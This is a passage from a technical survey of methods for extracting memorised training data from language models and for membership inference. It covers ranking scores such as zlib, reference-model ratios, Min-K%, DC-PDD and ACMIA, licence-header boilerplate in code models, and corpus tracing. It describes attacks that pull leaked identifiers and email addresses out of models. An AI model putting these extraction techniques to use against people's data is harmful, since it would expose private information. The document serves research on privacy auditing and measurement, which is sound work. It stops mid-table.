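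The Small score is therefore better for finding leaked identifiers, even though its hit rate is lower. It relies on the conjecture that a small model misses rare strings that a large one memorises, which Carlini and colleagues tested using a page in the training data that listed Reddit links, each repeated a different number of times. They gave each model the opening shared by these links and generated 10,000 continuations. Of the 13 links in their results table, GPT-2 XL produced the ten that occurred 33 times or more, Medium produced four, and Small produced none. Even when the researchers supplied a link's random characters and searched harder for the rest, Small completed only the link that occurred 359 times.

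This supports the conjecture for strings repeated dozens of times. It provides little evidence about strings that occurred only a few times, because XL did not produce the links that occurred 17 or 8 times either.

### Later tests of the same scores

*AttenMIA* (2026) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with an automatic check. It generated 14,000 continuations of web-page openings and measured how much each overlapped with the page's real continuation. It then correlated each score with this overlap, using only the 1,000 samples with the most overlap and the 1,000 with the least. Leaving out the samples in between tends to exaggerate correlations.

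The correlation with overlap was 0.32 for zlib, 0.07 for lowercase and 0.05 for Small. For perplexity it was −0.21, and a negative correlation is expected because low perplexity should go with high overlap. Perplexity therefore did better than lowercase and Small, which had both beaten it in the original study.

The difference probably comes from the measure. It would give a high score to a sample that completed a standard footer, but a very low one to a sample that copied a random identifier from some other page. The two high-scoring samples that *AttenMIA* prints are an alphabetical list of countries and the footer of Wikidot, a site that hosts wikis. A measure that scores such text highly will favour zlib over a small reference model.

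Picking out rare text is a harder test of the scores. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, used 1,000 passages that each occur once in the Pile. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 continuations and used each score to choose one. Plain likelihood, which ranks in the same order as perplexity here, identified the exact original for 50.8% of passages, compared with 50.1% for zlib and 43.7% for lowercase. The three scores finished in the same order on 15,000 passages.

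Zlib had little to correct in that task, because all 20 candidates continued the same passage and were about equally compressible. Nearly half of the chosen continuations were wrong, so the researchers next tested whether the scores could separate right continuations from wrong ones across different passages. Zlib did not help there either. On the larger set, its AUC was 0.829, compared with 0.833 for likelihood and 0.683 for lowercase. The best score, with an AUC of 0.875, compared the suffix's log-likelihood with and without its true prefix, which is close to how Tiwari and colleagues use Bayes' rule. Zlib's success on GPT-2 may have come mostly from removing loops, and wrong continuations of ordinary documents probably contain few of them.

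### Code models and licence headers

In source code, the main nuisance is the licence header, a block of legal text that programmers paste at the top of a file. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied CodeParrot, a Python code model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a 110-million-parameter version. The training data was public, so they could check outputs against it automatically. They counted an output as containing memorised code if at least six consecutive lines exactly matched the training data.

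They adapted four of the GPT-2 scores. The first three were perplexity, the ratio of the large model's log-loss to the small one's, and the ratio of log-loss to zlib size. The fourth was the average perplexity of a six-line window slid along the output, whereas Carlini and colleagues had used the lowest. The table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked outputs contained memorised code, for outputs of up to 256 and 512 tokens.

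| Score | CodeParrot, 256 | CodeParrot, 512 | Small version, 256 | Small version, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Large ÷ small model | 100 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| Log-loss ÷ zlib size | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over windows | 74 | 24 | 86 | 36 |

These rates are far better than GPT-2's, but the code models also produced memorised text much more often to begin with. Before any ranking, about 57% of CodeParrot's outputs and 43% of the small version's contained memorised code. On the longer outputs, ranking by average window perplexity did worse than choosing at random. The average depends heavily on the least predictable windows, so one unfamiliar stretch can push an output far down the list. Ranking by the lowest window perplexity avoids this.

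Perplexity and zlib got perfect scores, but when Yang and colleagues read the small version's top-ranked 256-token outputs, every memorised one that these two measures had found was licence text. The ratio of the two models did slightly worse in the table but found more varied material, and 12% of its memorised outputs contained program code. Perplexity failed on GPT-2 because loops of repeated text filled the top of the list, while on CodeParrot it found memorised text that was useless to anyone looking for leaked code.

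How an output begins also affects how much boilerplate it contains. Yang and colleagues sorted 381 memorised snippets from each of four ways of generating code, and a snippet could belong to several groups:

| How the output began | Licence or copyright | Import statements | Any program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 216 | 129 | 239 |
| No prompt, falling temperature | 288 | 80 | 100 |
| A function definition | 222 | 112 | 304 |
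| The most common memorised snippet | 150 | 211 | 330 |

The last method works because the most common snippet is a licence. When the prompt already contains the licence, the model generates what follows it in a file, often a list of import statements. These load standard libraries and can be as formulaic as the licence. The study counts them as program code, so its figures for code overstate how much distinctive material it extracted from the models.

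The same caution applies to its results for two larger models, InCoder and StarCoder. Yang and colleagues ranked 20,000 outputs from each by the ratio of two models' perplexities, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the top 100 from each. They found matches for 81 of InCoder's outputs and 75 of StarCoder's. About 90% of the InCoder matches and about 65% of the StarCoder matches involved program code.

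Throwing out every licence header also has a drawback, because it could remove personal details along with the legal text. CodeParrot's 20,000 unprompted outputs contained 914 email addresses that also occur in the training data. Some probably came from copyright notices, which often name the programmer.

### Generic code outside the licence header

Code can be generic even without licence text, because programmers solve common problems in similar ways. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often this produces a false match. They prompted OLMo-3-32B with the beginnings of Python functions from a late stage of its training, and gave the same prompts to a checkpoint from before that stage.

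The later model reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, but the earlier one already reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% were functions that the later model reproduced and the earlier one did not. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the earlier model had either seen nearly identical code or worked out standard code from the context. They had kept only functions with meaningful logic, so the share of generic matches in unfiltered code could well be higher.

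They also tested whether the generated functions worked like the originals, using an AI agent to run both on the same inputs. Of the functions that text matching had flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, and many of these shared only boilerplate, documentation or fragments with it. Text matching also missed 92.2% of the functions that reproduced the original's behaviour, because the model had written the same logic in different words.

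Some methods try to remove generic code, or give it less weight, before calculating a score. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) drops tokens that a programming language's syntax makes inevitable, since they would be the same whoever wrote the code. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes SERSEM, a method that gives less weight to such tokens and more to comments, long variable names and text strings. SERSEM had an AUC of 0.79 on two StarCoder2 models, but it also used the models' internal activations, so the weighting may explain only part of that result. Licence headers are comments, so a method that favours comments needs another way to exclude them.

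Another approach is to alter the input and see how much the model's performance drops, on the theory that memorised answers are fragile. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight code models this way by rewording instructions and renaming variables. Performance dropped unexpectedly little on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of being in the training data. The models may have learned general skills, but Djiré and colleagues also suggest that a model that saw very many copies of a text may tolerate small changes to it. If so, such tests would be least reliable on heavily copied code.

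### What ranking a model's output misses

The 604 examples from GPT-2 are a lower bound on what it had memorised. They amount to 0.1% of the 600,000 samples, but the researchers inspected only 1,800 samples and may also have missed memorised text among those. GPT-2 produced several working links whose source the researchers could not find, and they did not count these as memorised.

Whether GPT-2 reproduces memorised text also depends on the prompt. None of the 273 examples that began with web text could be reliably reproduced from the same short opening, but nearly all could be reproduced when the researchers supplied everything that came before the memorised part. GPT-2 continued π correctly for 25 digits after "3.14159" and for 799 digits after "pi is 3.14159".

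Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, investigated how much the manual checking had missed. They estimated that the original attack had verified only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. They used a similar attack on nine open models, starting each sample with five tokens from Wikipedia, but checked the output by searching the full training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose this length after finding that recent news articles, apart from quotations, shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with older text.

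Each model generated a billion tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of each model's tokens belonged to matching passages, which contained from about 365,000 to 2.9 million different 50-token strings. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the earlier attacks had already been producing large amounts of training data, and that the reported amounts were low mostly because the output was hard to check. They did not rank the output by perplexity. A filter removed low-entropy matches such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers, but it would let licences through, so these totals also mix boilerplate with rare text.

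The totals also depend on how much text a model generates. With 500 times as much output, the number of different strings from the six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo rose from about 590,000 to more than 30 million. A passage that a model has memorised but not yet produced is missing from the ranking, so its absence is not evidence that the model didn't train on it. A hit rate of 67% covers only the candidates near the top of one list, so it is not the chance of detecting a particular document.

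## Tracing low-perplexity text back to the training corpus

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for passages that the model predicts well and count the copies. The count can distinguish a licence from a phone number, which perplexity cannot do. Researchers speed up these searches with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All copies of a string are therefore next to each other, and a program can count them without reading the whole corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this method to search 4.6 trillion training tokens for the wording of a model's answers, taking about 4.5 seconds per answer.

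### Low-perplexity windows from Pythia

Wuhrmann and colleagues tested the idea that a long run of very predictable tokens is either a degenerate loop or a copy of training text. They chose 40 Wikipedia articles from the Pile on each of four subjects: cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. They used a random quotation of 20 to 40 tokens from each article as a prompt. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continued each prompt five times, producing 800 outputs.

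The researchers then marked every run in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. This is stricter than requiring a low average perplexity, because a single token below 0.9 ends the run. Runs of at least six tokens averaged 12 to 14 tokens, depending on the subject. The researchers cut these runs into six-token windows, each starting one token after the last, so a nine-token run gave four windows. They then searched the Pile for exact copies of each window.

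The 0.9 cut-off is looser than it seems because the researchers calculated probabilities at the temperature they used for generation, 0.7, which raises the probability of the most likely token. If only two tokens are plausible, a probability of 0.9 at that temperature corresponds to 0.82 at the normal temperature of 1, and a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 0.2 corresponds to 0.61. This helps explain why lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of windows on genetics from 1,337 to 8,787.

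The table shows how many copies of the windows the search found. The last row combines the four subjects, weighting each by its number of windows.

| Subject | Windows | No copies | 1–4 copies | 5–49 copies | 50 or more | Repeats the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 62% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 32% |
| Drugs | 988 | 33% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 50% | 7.9% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 64% | 7.7% | 11% | 17% | 29% |
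| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 75% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 8% | 15% |
| All | 4,701 | 59% | 9% | 11% | 21% | 21% |

Of the 4,701 windows, 1,909 (41%) occurred in the Pile. The paper's text gives the unmatched share as 30% to 60%, but its table implies 33% to 75%.

About half of the matched windows had 50 or more copies. The researchers call these "frequently encountered text", and the ones with the most copies are licence terms, legal disclaimers and HTML tags. This group is largest for drugs, which they attribute to long drug names and the many biomedical papers in the Pile. They call windows with one to four copies "memorization", those with 5 to 49 "segmental replication" and those with none "synthetic coherence". About 20% of all windows had between 1 and 49 copies, few enough that a person could read every source for a given window.

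### Problems with six-token matches

A six-token match with the training corpus is too short to rule out chance, because an ordinary new sentence will often contain one. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched three training corpora for matches to sentences, excluding any sentence that occurred there in full. The remaining sentences still shared runs averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training data, and the longest shared run was 49 tokens.

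Wuhrmann and colleagues' examples confirm this. Their "memorization" group includes "alcohol, sugar, water, and" and "to the evaluation of a cryptographic". A model can write either phrase without having memorised anything, and a low count means only that few people used those exact words.

High counts can also mislead, because a short window has at least as many copies as any longer passage that contains it. "Standards and Technology (NIST)" is in the most-copied group, but the same words could come from a memorised memo that appears only once in the corpus. Counting copies of the longest matching stretch would avoid this problem.

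The prompts also inflated the number of matches. About 21% of the windows repeated part of the prompt, and since the prompts came from the Pile, those windows would usually match even if the model had only copied the prompt. The paper mentions these repeats when describing the matched windows. If all of them matched, they would make up about half of the 1,909 matches, and only about a quarter of the other windows would match.

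The search may also have missed real matches because Pythia and the search index use different tokenisers. This is a particular risk when a window starts or ends partway through a word. Wuhrmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend building the index with the model's own tokeniser, but they do not estimate how many of the unmatched windows it accounts for.

Repetition loops probably account for some of the rest. In one output, Pythia shortened a sentence from the prompt to "Standards provide a focus for cryptanalysis" and then kept repeating it. Repetition alone makes text predictable, and a long loop produces many windows. The average run lengths imply that the 4,701 windows came from only about 600 runs, so a few long loops could noticeably change the percentages.

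The share of matches barely changed with model size. On genetics, it was 34% for the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 36% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. But Prashanth and colleagues, using versions of these models trained on deduplicated data, found that the larger one had memorised four times as many passages. If most matches came from memorisation, the share would probably rise with model size.

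The cut-offs of 5 and 50 copies are arbitrary, as Wuhrmann and colleagues acknowledge, and the data shows no clear clusters that would justify them. Their most useful result is probably that so many highly predictable windows had no match. This is striking because six-token matches are so easy to get, even if the tokenisers caused some of the misses. A run of near-certain tokens is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is copying.

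### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues took every passage that passed their test for memorisation, an exact 32-token completion, and sorted it into one of three kinds, named after ways that people remember text:

| Kind | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies of the 32-token continuation | Page footers, scripture, licences, web code |
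| Reconstruction | Fewer copies, but the text follows a repeating or counting template | Page numbers, chapter lists, numbered variables |
| Recollection | Everything else | Legal citations, less common Bible translations, irregular code |

Recitation covers boilerplate, while reconstruction covers repetition and simple patterns. To detect a template, a program splits the text into pieces and converts numbers in other bases to decimal. It then looks for a repeating cycle in which every position either stays the same or changes by a fixed amount from one cycle to the next. For example, in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", both numbers go up by one each time.

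Recitation was by far the most common kind at every model size:

| Model size | Memorised passages | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 411,448 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,032,872 | 85.1% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 1,680,296 | 84.3% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| 12 billion | 1,871,216 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

The percentages for the largest model are recalculated from the paper's counts, because the published percentages (84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%) do not match those counts. The mistake affects one of the paper's conclusions. Prashanth and colleagues report a sudden rise in reconstruction near the end of training and suggest that the model had learned to generalise more complex templates. In the counts, reconstruction's share fell slightly over that period, from 3.0% to 2.9%.

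The number of reconstructed passages rose 1.8-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while recited passages rose 4.3-fold and recollected passages 13.5-fold. Even the smallest model could continue many simple templates, but it had memorised far fewer passages with only a few copies in the training corpus. This supports using a small model from the same family as a baseline.

The researchers set the boundary for recitation at six copies because perplexity best separates memorised from unmemorised text there. They found this point by using KL divergence to compare the 12-billion-parameter model's perplexity distributions for the two kinds of text. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Cut-offs of more than 1 or more than 10 copies generally did no better at predicting memorisation.

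Perplexity is therefore most informative about text with few copies, which is also the text that privacy investigators most want to find. It becomes less informative as the number of copies grows, probably because copying lowers perplexity even when it does not lead to exact memorisation. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that Pythia models complete strings of tokens with lower loss when those strings are more frequent in their training data. A licence can therefore have low perplexity even if the model gets one of the 32 tokens wrong and so fails the memorisation test.

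It also matters which part of a passage has low perplexity. Prashanth and colleagues trained a statistical model for each of three kinds of text to predict whether Pythia had memorised a passage. A predictable continuation was a sign of memorisation in all three, but a predictable prompt was a sign against it, except in templates. The researchers explain that an unusual prompt often has only one continuation in the training data, so it identifies the passage almost uniquely. Averaging perplexity over the prompt and continuation therefore combines two opposing signals, so it is better to score the continuation separately.

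For text with fewer than six copies, extra copies made memorisation more likely and rare tokens made it less likely. With six or more, extra copies made little difference. The rare-token result suggests that strange names and codes are not always easy for a model to memorise, although the analysis considers only simple linear relationships.

The main weakness of the three categories is that the duplicate count includes only exact copies. The passages labelled as recollection include a Bible verse about entering "through the narrow door", which has four exact copies, and a legal standard from the US Supreme Court case *Williams v. Taylor*, which has five. Other translations and citations have almost the same wording, so neither passage is obscure. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model memorised the small differences between versions. A filter that kept only text with fewer than six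 exact copies would therefore keep some very well-known passages.

### What the most predictable 50-character strings are

Developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret, so tracing a model's output requires a substitute corpus. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted a string as reproduced if at least 50 consecutive characters occurred in that text, after discounting any overlap with the prompt. This discount addresses the problem of repeated prompts in the Pythia study.

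Reproduced strings made up about 7% to 15% of the models' writing. Some were distinctive, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which occurs on only a few web pages. Others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

To see whether perplexity could separate reproduced text from the rest, Aerni and colleagues sampled 50-character snippets and scored them with Pythia-70M. They did the same for human writing posted after the models' training data ended:

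| Writer | Median perplexity, found on the web | Median perplexity, not found |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 281.9 | 369.6 |
| Humans | 277.8 | 414.5 |

The reproduced snippets were more predictable, but this is not evidence that the models memorised them. Pythia-70M did not write any of the text, so its score measures how ordinary the wording is. The gap is even larger in human writing, where a language model's memorisation cannot explain it. The simplest explanation is that common wording is easier to predict and more likely to occur somewhere on the web.

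The snippets with the lowest perplexity were almost all patterns or standard web text. Those from the models' writing were:

- the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, in mathematical markup
- the closing brackets of a piece of JavaScript
- the opening tags of an HTML page
- part of the alphabet, separated by commas
- the first Fibonacci numbers

In the human writing, the two lowest-scoring snippets repeated an underscore and a backslash. The next lowest were the beginnings of links to PubMed Central, Wikimedia, YouTube and Wikipedia, along with "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". Neither list had any private information at the top.

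### Filtering by duplicate count

Searching for longer matches greatly reduces chance matches, but most of the remaining matches are widely copied text. Barmina and colleagues used three models with public training data and generated 10,000 outputs for each combination of model, corpus and prompt type. They searched for matches of at least 50 tokens, leaving out loops. With no prompt, 41.4% of the outputs from OLMo 3 32B contained such a match. Of the 100 matched outputs they inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code. For Comma, a smaller model trained on openly licensed text, about half were licences and code.

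They then counted copies of the first 50 tokens of each long match. The median count ranged from 18 to 71 in OLMo 3's training data and from 10 to 149 in Comma's main corpus, depending on the type of prompt. When they prompted Comma with the openings of training documents, 13.6% of its outputs contained a long match, but only 5.1% contained one that occurred just once in the corpus. Counting copies ruled out more than half of the outputs with long matches but left many that could contain rare text.

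A duplicate count identifies the licences that still rank near the top after dividing by zlib size, but it misses simple patterns. The page numbers from 181 to 202, for instance, have only two exact copies in Prashanth and colleagues' data, so by count alone they look as rare as someone's contact details. Comparison with a reference model would remove them, so an investigator looking for rare memorised text needs both checks.

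A privacy investigator should count the documents that contain a string rather than its total occurrences, which is how *k*-eidetic memorisation is defined. Otherwise, the filter would treat a code repeated many times on a single page as boilerplate and discard it. To find near-copies, such as different translations of a verse, the search has to allow small changes in wording.

To filter matches, Liu and colleagues multiply together the corpus-wide frequencies of all the tokens in each matching stretch and keep the stretches with the lowest products. For a 450-token answer, they keep 23 stretches. This method favours long matches with unusual words, and it led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest matches did. In effect, it is a crude reference model that ignores word order. It removes short stock phrases, but a licence full of legal terms or a line of lorem ipsum could easily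 get through.

### Why a match does not identify the source

Finding a passage in the training data shows only that the model could have learned it from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users of their tool not to treat the documents it retrieves as causes of the model's answer.

Text that appears in many documents is hard to trace to a single source. Barmina and colleagues tested their search tool on 360 passages taken from known documents. It found every passage but failed to return the original document for three of them, because each occurred in more than ten documents and the tool retrieves at most ten. A search that returned every copy would produce a longer list of candidates without identifying the source.

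A document can also match because it covers the same subject. One of Wuhrmann and colleagues' prompts was about message authentication codes, which let a recipient check that nobody has altered a message. A window in the output had exactly one match in the Pile, in GitHub software documentation on the same topic. Both texts describe the key as "a secret known only to the sender and" the recipient. The researchers suggest that the document may have influenced the output, since the two share a subject. But the prompt had already set that subject, and this is a natural way to describe such a key, so the model could have produced the phrase without that document.

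Knowing which document a prompt came from also does not establish the source of the output. When Barmina and colleagues prompted models with the first 50 tokens of training documents, 9.0% to 13.6% of the outputs contained a long match. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens of the same document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

The strongest evidence comes from removing the matching text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes models retrained after the researchers deleted every exact copy of the 50-token passages that the original models could complete. The new models still completed up to 40% of those passages. The researchers searched for text similar to a random selection of them and found near-duplicates every time. Tracing these passages to their exact copies would therefore have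 identified documents that were not necessary for the completions.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because a model can learn a passage that an exact search of the training corpus won't find. The same researchers took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a 0.5-billion-parameter model could complete the original word for word.

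## Tests on labelled members and non-members

Searching a training corpus shows where a predictable passage could have come from, but not how often a score flags text that the model never trained on. Measuring that requires texts labelled as members (known to be in the training data) or non-members (known to be outside it). Researchers score both groups in the same way, then count the members correctly flagged at a given threshold and the non-members wrongly flagged.

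### Counting false alarms

AUC summarises how well a score separates the two groups across all thresholds. Many of those thresholds are useless in practice because they flag a large share of all text. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is a more practical measure. Researchers set the threshold so that it flags, for example, only 1% of non-members, then report the share of members it flags. Random guessing would flag 1% of members. Outside a benchmark, an investigator needs comparable non-members to set this threshold, as in a conformal test.

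The false positive rate has to be low because most of the text an investigator checks was not in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate documents are members. A test that flags 1% of non-members wrongly flags 990 documents. If it finds 5% of the members, it correctly flags only 50, so about 95% of the flagged documents are non-members.

Labels usually record whether a document was in the training data, but boilerplate in a non-member document may also appear in documents that were. For example, a web page outside the training data might consist mostly of the MIT licence, which the model memorised from other pages. If a test flags that page, it counts as a false positive, even though the model did memorise the text.

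### Difficulty calibration

Watson and colleagues designed difficulty calibration to reduce false positives on easy non-members. With several reference models, their score is

$$s^{\text{cal}}(h,x)=s(h,x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s(g_j,x)$$

where *h* is the target model, *g*₁ to *g*ₘ are reference models trained on other data from the same source, and *s* is any score that tends to be higher for members, such as minus the loss.

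Calibration raised the AUC by up to about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it raised the AUC of a score based on the model's gradients from 0.678 to 0.787. On the related CIFAR-100, however, it lowered the AUC of a score based on the model's confidence from 0.852 to 0.707.

On CIFAR-10, calibrating the loss-based score raised its AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 but lowered its accuracy from 0.712 to 0.657. Accuracy gives missed members and false alarms equal weight, so it can hide an improvement among the highest-scoring examples, which are the ones an investigator would act on.

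Many of these classifiers overfitted far more than a large language model usually does. The CIFAR-100 model classified 93.8% of its training images correctly but only 37.3% of new ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.0% on training images and 98.9% on new ones. Calibrating the loss there raised the AUC only from 0.505 to 0.519. Subtracting difficulty removes noise, but it cannot separate members from non-members if training on an example barely changed the model's prediction of it.

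The reference models were also trained on data from the same source as the target's, with the same training settings, which takes a lot of compute to replicate for a language model. To use less compute, Watson and colleagues continued training the target on fresh data until it partly forgot its original examples, then used the result as the reference. On German credit records, this raised the AUC about half as much as a separately trained reference did. Later researchers working on language models have often tried to avoid using a second model.

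### Scoring the least likely tokens

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which ignores most of a passage. It averages the log-probabilities of only the *K*% of tokens that the model found least likely. If *E* is the set of those tokens, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i\in E}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

A higher score (closer to zero) counts as evidence of membership. The researchers reasoned that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. They tried values of *K* from 10 to 50 on separate data and chose 20.

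Averaging over only the least likely tokens reduces the effect of stock wording. In the earlier example of 94 predictable tokens followed by six random characters, the average log-loss over all the tokens is 0.05 nats if the model has memorised the characters and 0.26 if it has not. Over the 20 least likely tokens, the averages are 0.05 and 1.11, so the difference is about five times as large.

Min-K% also helps with short loops. Ten copies of the cat sentence have an average log-loss of 0.28, but the 12 least likely tokens average 0.95, and half of them come from the first copy. With a hundred copies, the average over the least likely fifth falls to 0.19, and the loop looks memorised again.

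Min-K% can miss a memorised string inside unfamiliar prose, because the surrounding words determine the score. The 50-token window used on GPT-2 has the opposite bias, since it scores only the most predictable stretch. Min-K% is therefore better for testing whether a model trained on a whole document than for finding one leaked phone number in it.

Min-K% can also misclassify texts that use common words. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) illustrates this with two invented texts. The one outside the training data uses ordinary words such as "boys" and "great", and scores −0.88. The one in the training data uses "erudite" and "conundrum", and scores −2.94. Min-K% wrongly rates the first text as more likely to be training data because even its least likely words are fairly common.

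### Correcting for common words and repetition

Zhang and colleagues' method, DC-PDD, gives more credit for predicting rare words than common ones. It needs no second language model, only word counts from a large public collection. They used about 15 GB of web text for English. If *q* is a token's share of all tokens in that collection, its score is

$$\alpha_i=\min\big\{-p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,\ln q(x_i),\;a\big\}$$

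The passage's score is the average of α over the first occurrence of each token. The cap *a* stops a few tokens from dominating.

Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to two tokens, one that makes up 5% of the collection and another that makes up a millionth of it. Without a cap, they score 2.7 and 12.4. A run of ordinary words therefore scores much lower than an equally predictable run of unusual ones.

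However, the cap can remove most of this difference. Zhang and colleagues set the cap to 10 for books but 0.01 for Wikipedia and patents. At 0.01, the common token reaches the cap once the model gives it a probability of about 0.3%, and the rare one at about 0.07%, so almost every token that the model predicts at all well scores the same. In those experiments, DC-PDD must have worked largely by counting very unlikely tokens, which makes it closer to Min-K% than you would expect from its formula.

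Counting only first occurrences deals with loops. Ten copies of the cat sentence contain 60 tokens, but only six enter the average, all from the first copy. Lorem ipsum is harder to exclude because its words are rare in ordinary text and a model can predict them well, so they get large scores when the cap is high.

A simpler correction for repetition comes from Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They define token diversity *d* as the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number, and use

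$$f(x)=\frac{\text{average log-loss}}{d}$$

Low scores suggest membership. One copy of the cat sentence has a diversity of 1 if "The" and "the" are separate tokens, so its score stays at 1.80. Ten copies have a diversity of 0.1, which raises their score from 0.28 to 2.75. The repeated text now looks less like training data than the single sentence. The correction barely helps with counting sequences, because most of the numbers differ.

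On source code from GitHub, dividing by diversity raised the share of members found using the loss of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 45.9% to 69.78%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Code contains many repeated symbols and formulas, so the correction could plausibly help there. But the same gain could appear if the non-members happened to be more repetitive than the members. Scoring the texts by diversity alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

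Chang and colleagues also found that average loss separated members from non-members over the first 100 tokens but hardly at all over the last 100. By the end of a document, the model has so much context that it predicts both kinds of text well. They therefore ignore the later tokens and measure how quickly the loss falls along the text. Their full method combines several such signals. At a 1% false positive rate on the smallest Pythia model, it found 23.37% of members, compared with 12.23% for Min-K% and 6.69% for plain loss.

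### Comparing a model with its own predictions

The target model supplies another baseline, because at each position it gives probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one in the text. The entropy of this distribution is the average log-loss the model would have if the next token came from its own predictions:

$$H_i=-\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})\ln p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that when a model generates a long text, the text's average log-loss converges to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. They call texts with this property "typical". Text from other sources need not be typical. Under the open model Llama 3.1 8B, a recent article from *Harper's Magazine* and an essay-length output from ChatGPT both had log-losses several standard deviations above the average entropy.

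Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had log-losses several standard deviations below the model's entropy. For *Alice*, the average entropy was only 0.11 bits per token, and the model gave about 99% probability to the actual next tokens. Outside text should normally have a log-loss at least as high as text the model generates itself, so a lower log-loss on a famous book is good evidence of memorisation. The test needs no second model because the entropy already accounts for the model's uncertainty at each point.

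Comparing log-loss with entropy does not exclude every kind of generic text. Suppose that throughout a long stretch of repeated text, the model gives each actual token a probability of 0.95 and one alternative the remaining 0.05. The entropy is 0.20 nats per token and the log-loss is 0.05. Over 1,000 tokens, the total gap is more than seven standard deviations, although the model need not have memorised anything. Text that always follows the model's first choice will have a log-loss below its entropy, whether the choice comes from memory, a rule or repetition. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest that such a result for a long excerpt from a human-written book makes it nearly certain that the book was in the training data. That claim is safer for continuous prose than for books containing long tables or refrains.

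Min-K%++ turns the same comparison into a score for each token. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) sets it out, the formula is

$$z_i=\frac{\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own prediction. The mean μ is minus the entropy, so the numerator is the entropy minus the log-loss. The final score is the average of the lowest *K*% of these values.

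Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, use temperature instead. Their method, ACMIA, recalculates the model's probabilities at a temperature τ. A temperature below 1 imitates a model that has overfitted its training data, while one above 1 imitates a model that has not trained enough. If *p*τ is the adjusted probability and *F* is the set of first occurrences, the simplest version is

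$$\text{AC}(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(1-\tau)\,\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x_i\in F}\big[\ln p_\tau(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\big]$$

The sign ensures that high values count as evidence of membership whether the temperature rises or falls. Of two other versions, one measures how fast the log-probability changes with temperature, and the other standardises it as Min-K%++ does.

Zare Zade and colleagues argue that training tends to place its examples at peaks of the model's probability, so that small changes to an example make it less likely. Their derivation assumes that text can change by tiny amounts, but real text changes one token at a time, so the derivation is better read as motivation than as proof.

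Three hypothetical tokens illustrate what raises these scores. The first has probability 0.95, with one alternative at 0.05. The second has probability 0.5, with fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. The third is the 0.05 alternative to the first.

| Token in the text | Log-probability | Entropy minus log-loss | Min-K%++ token score | ACMIA at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
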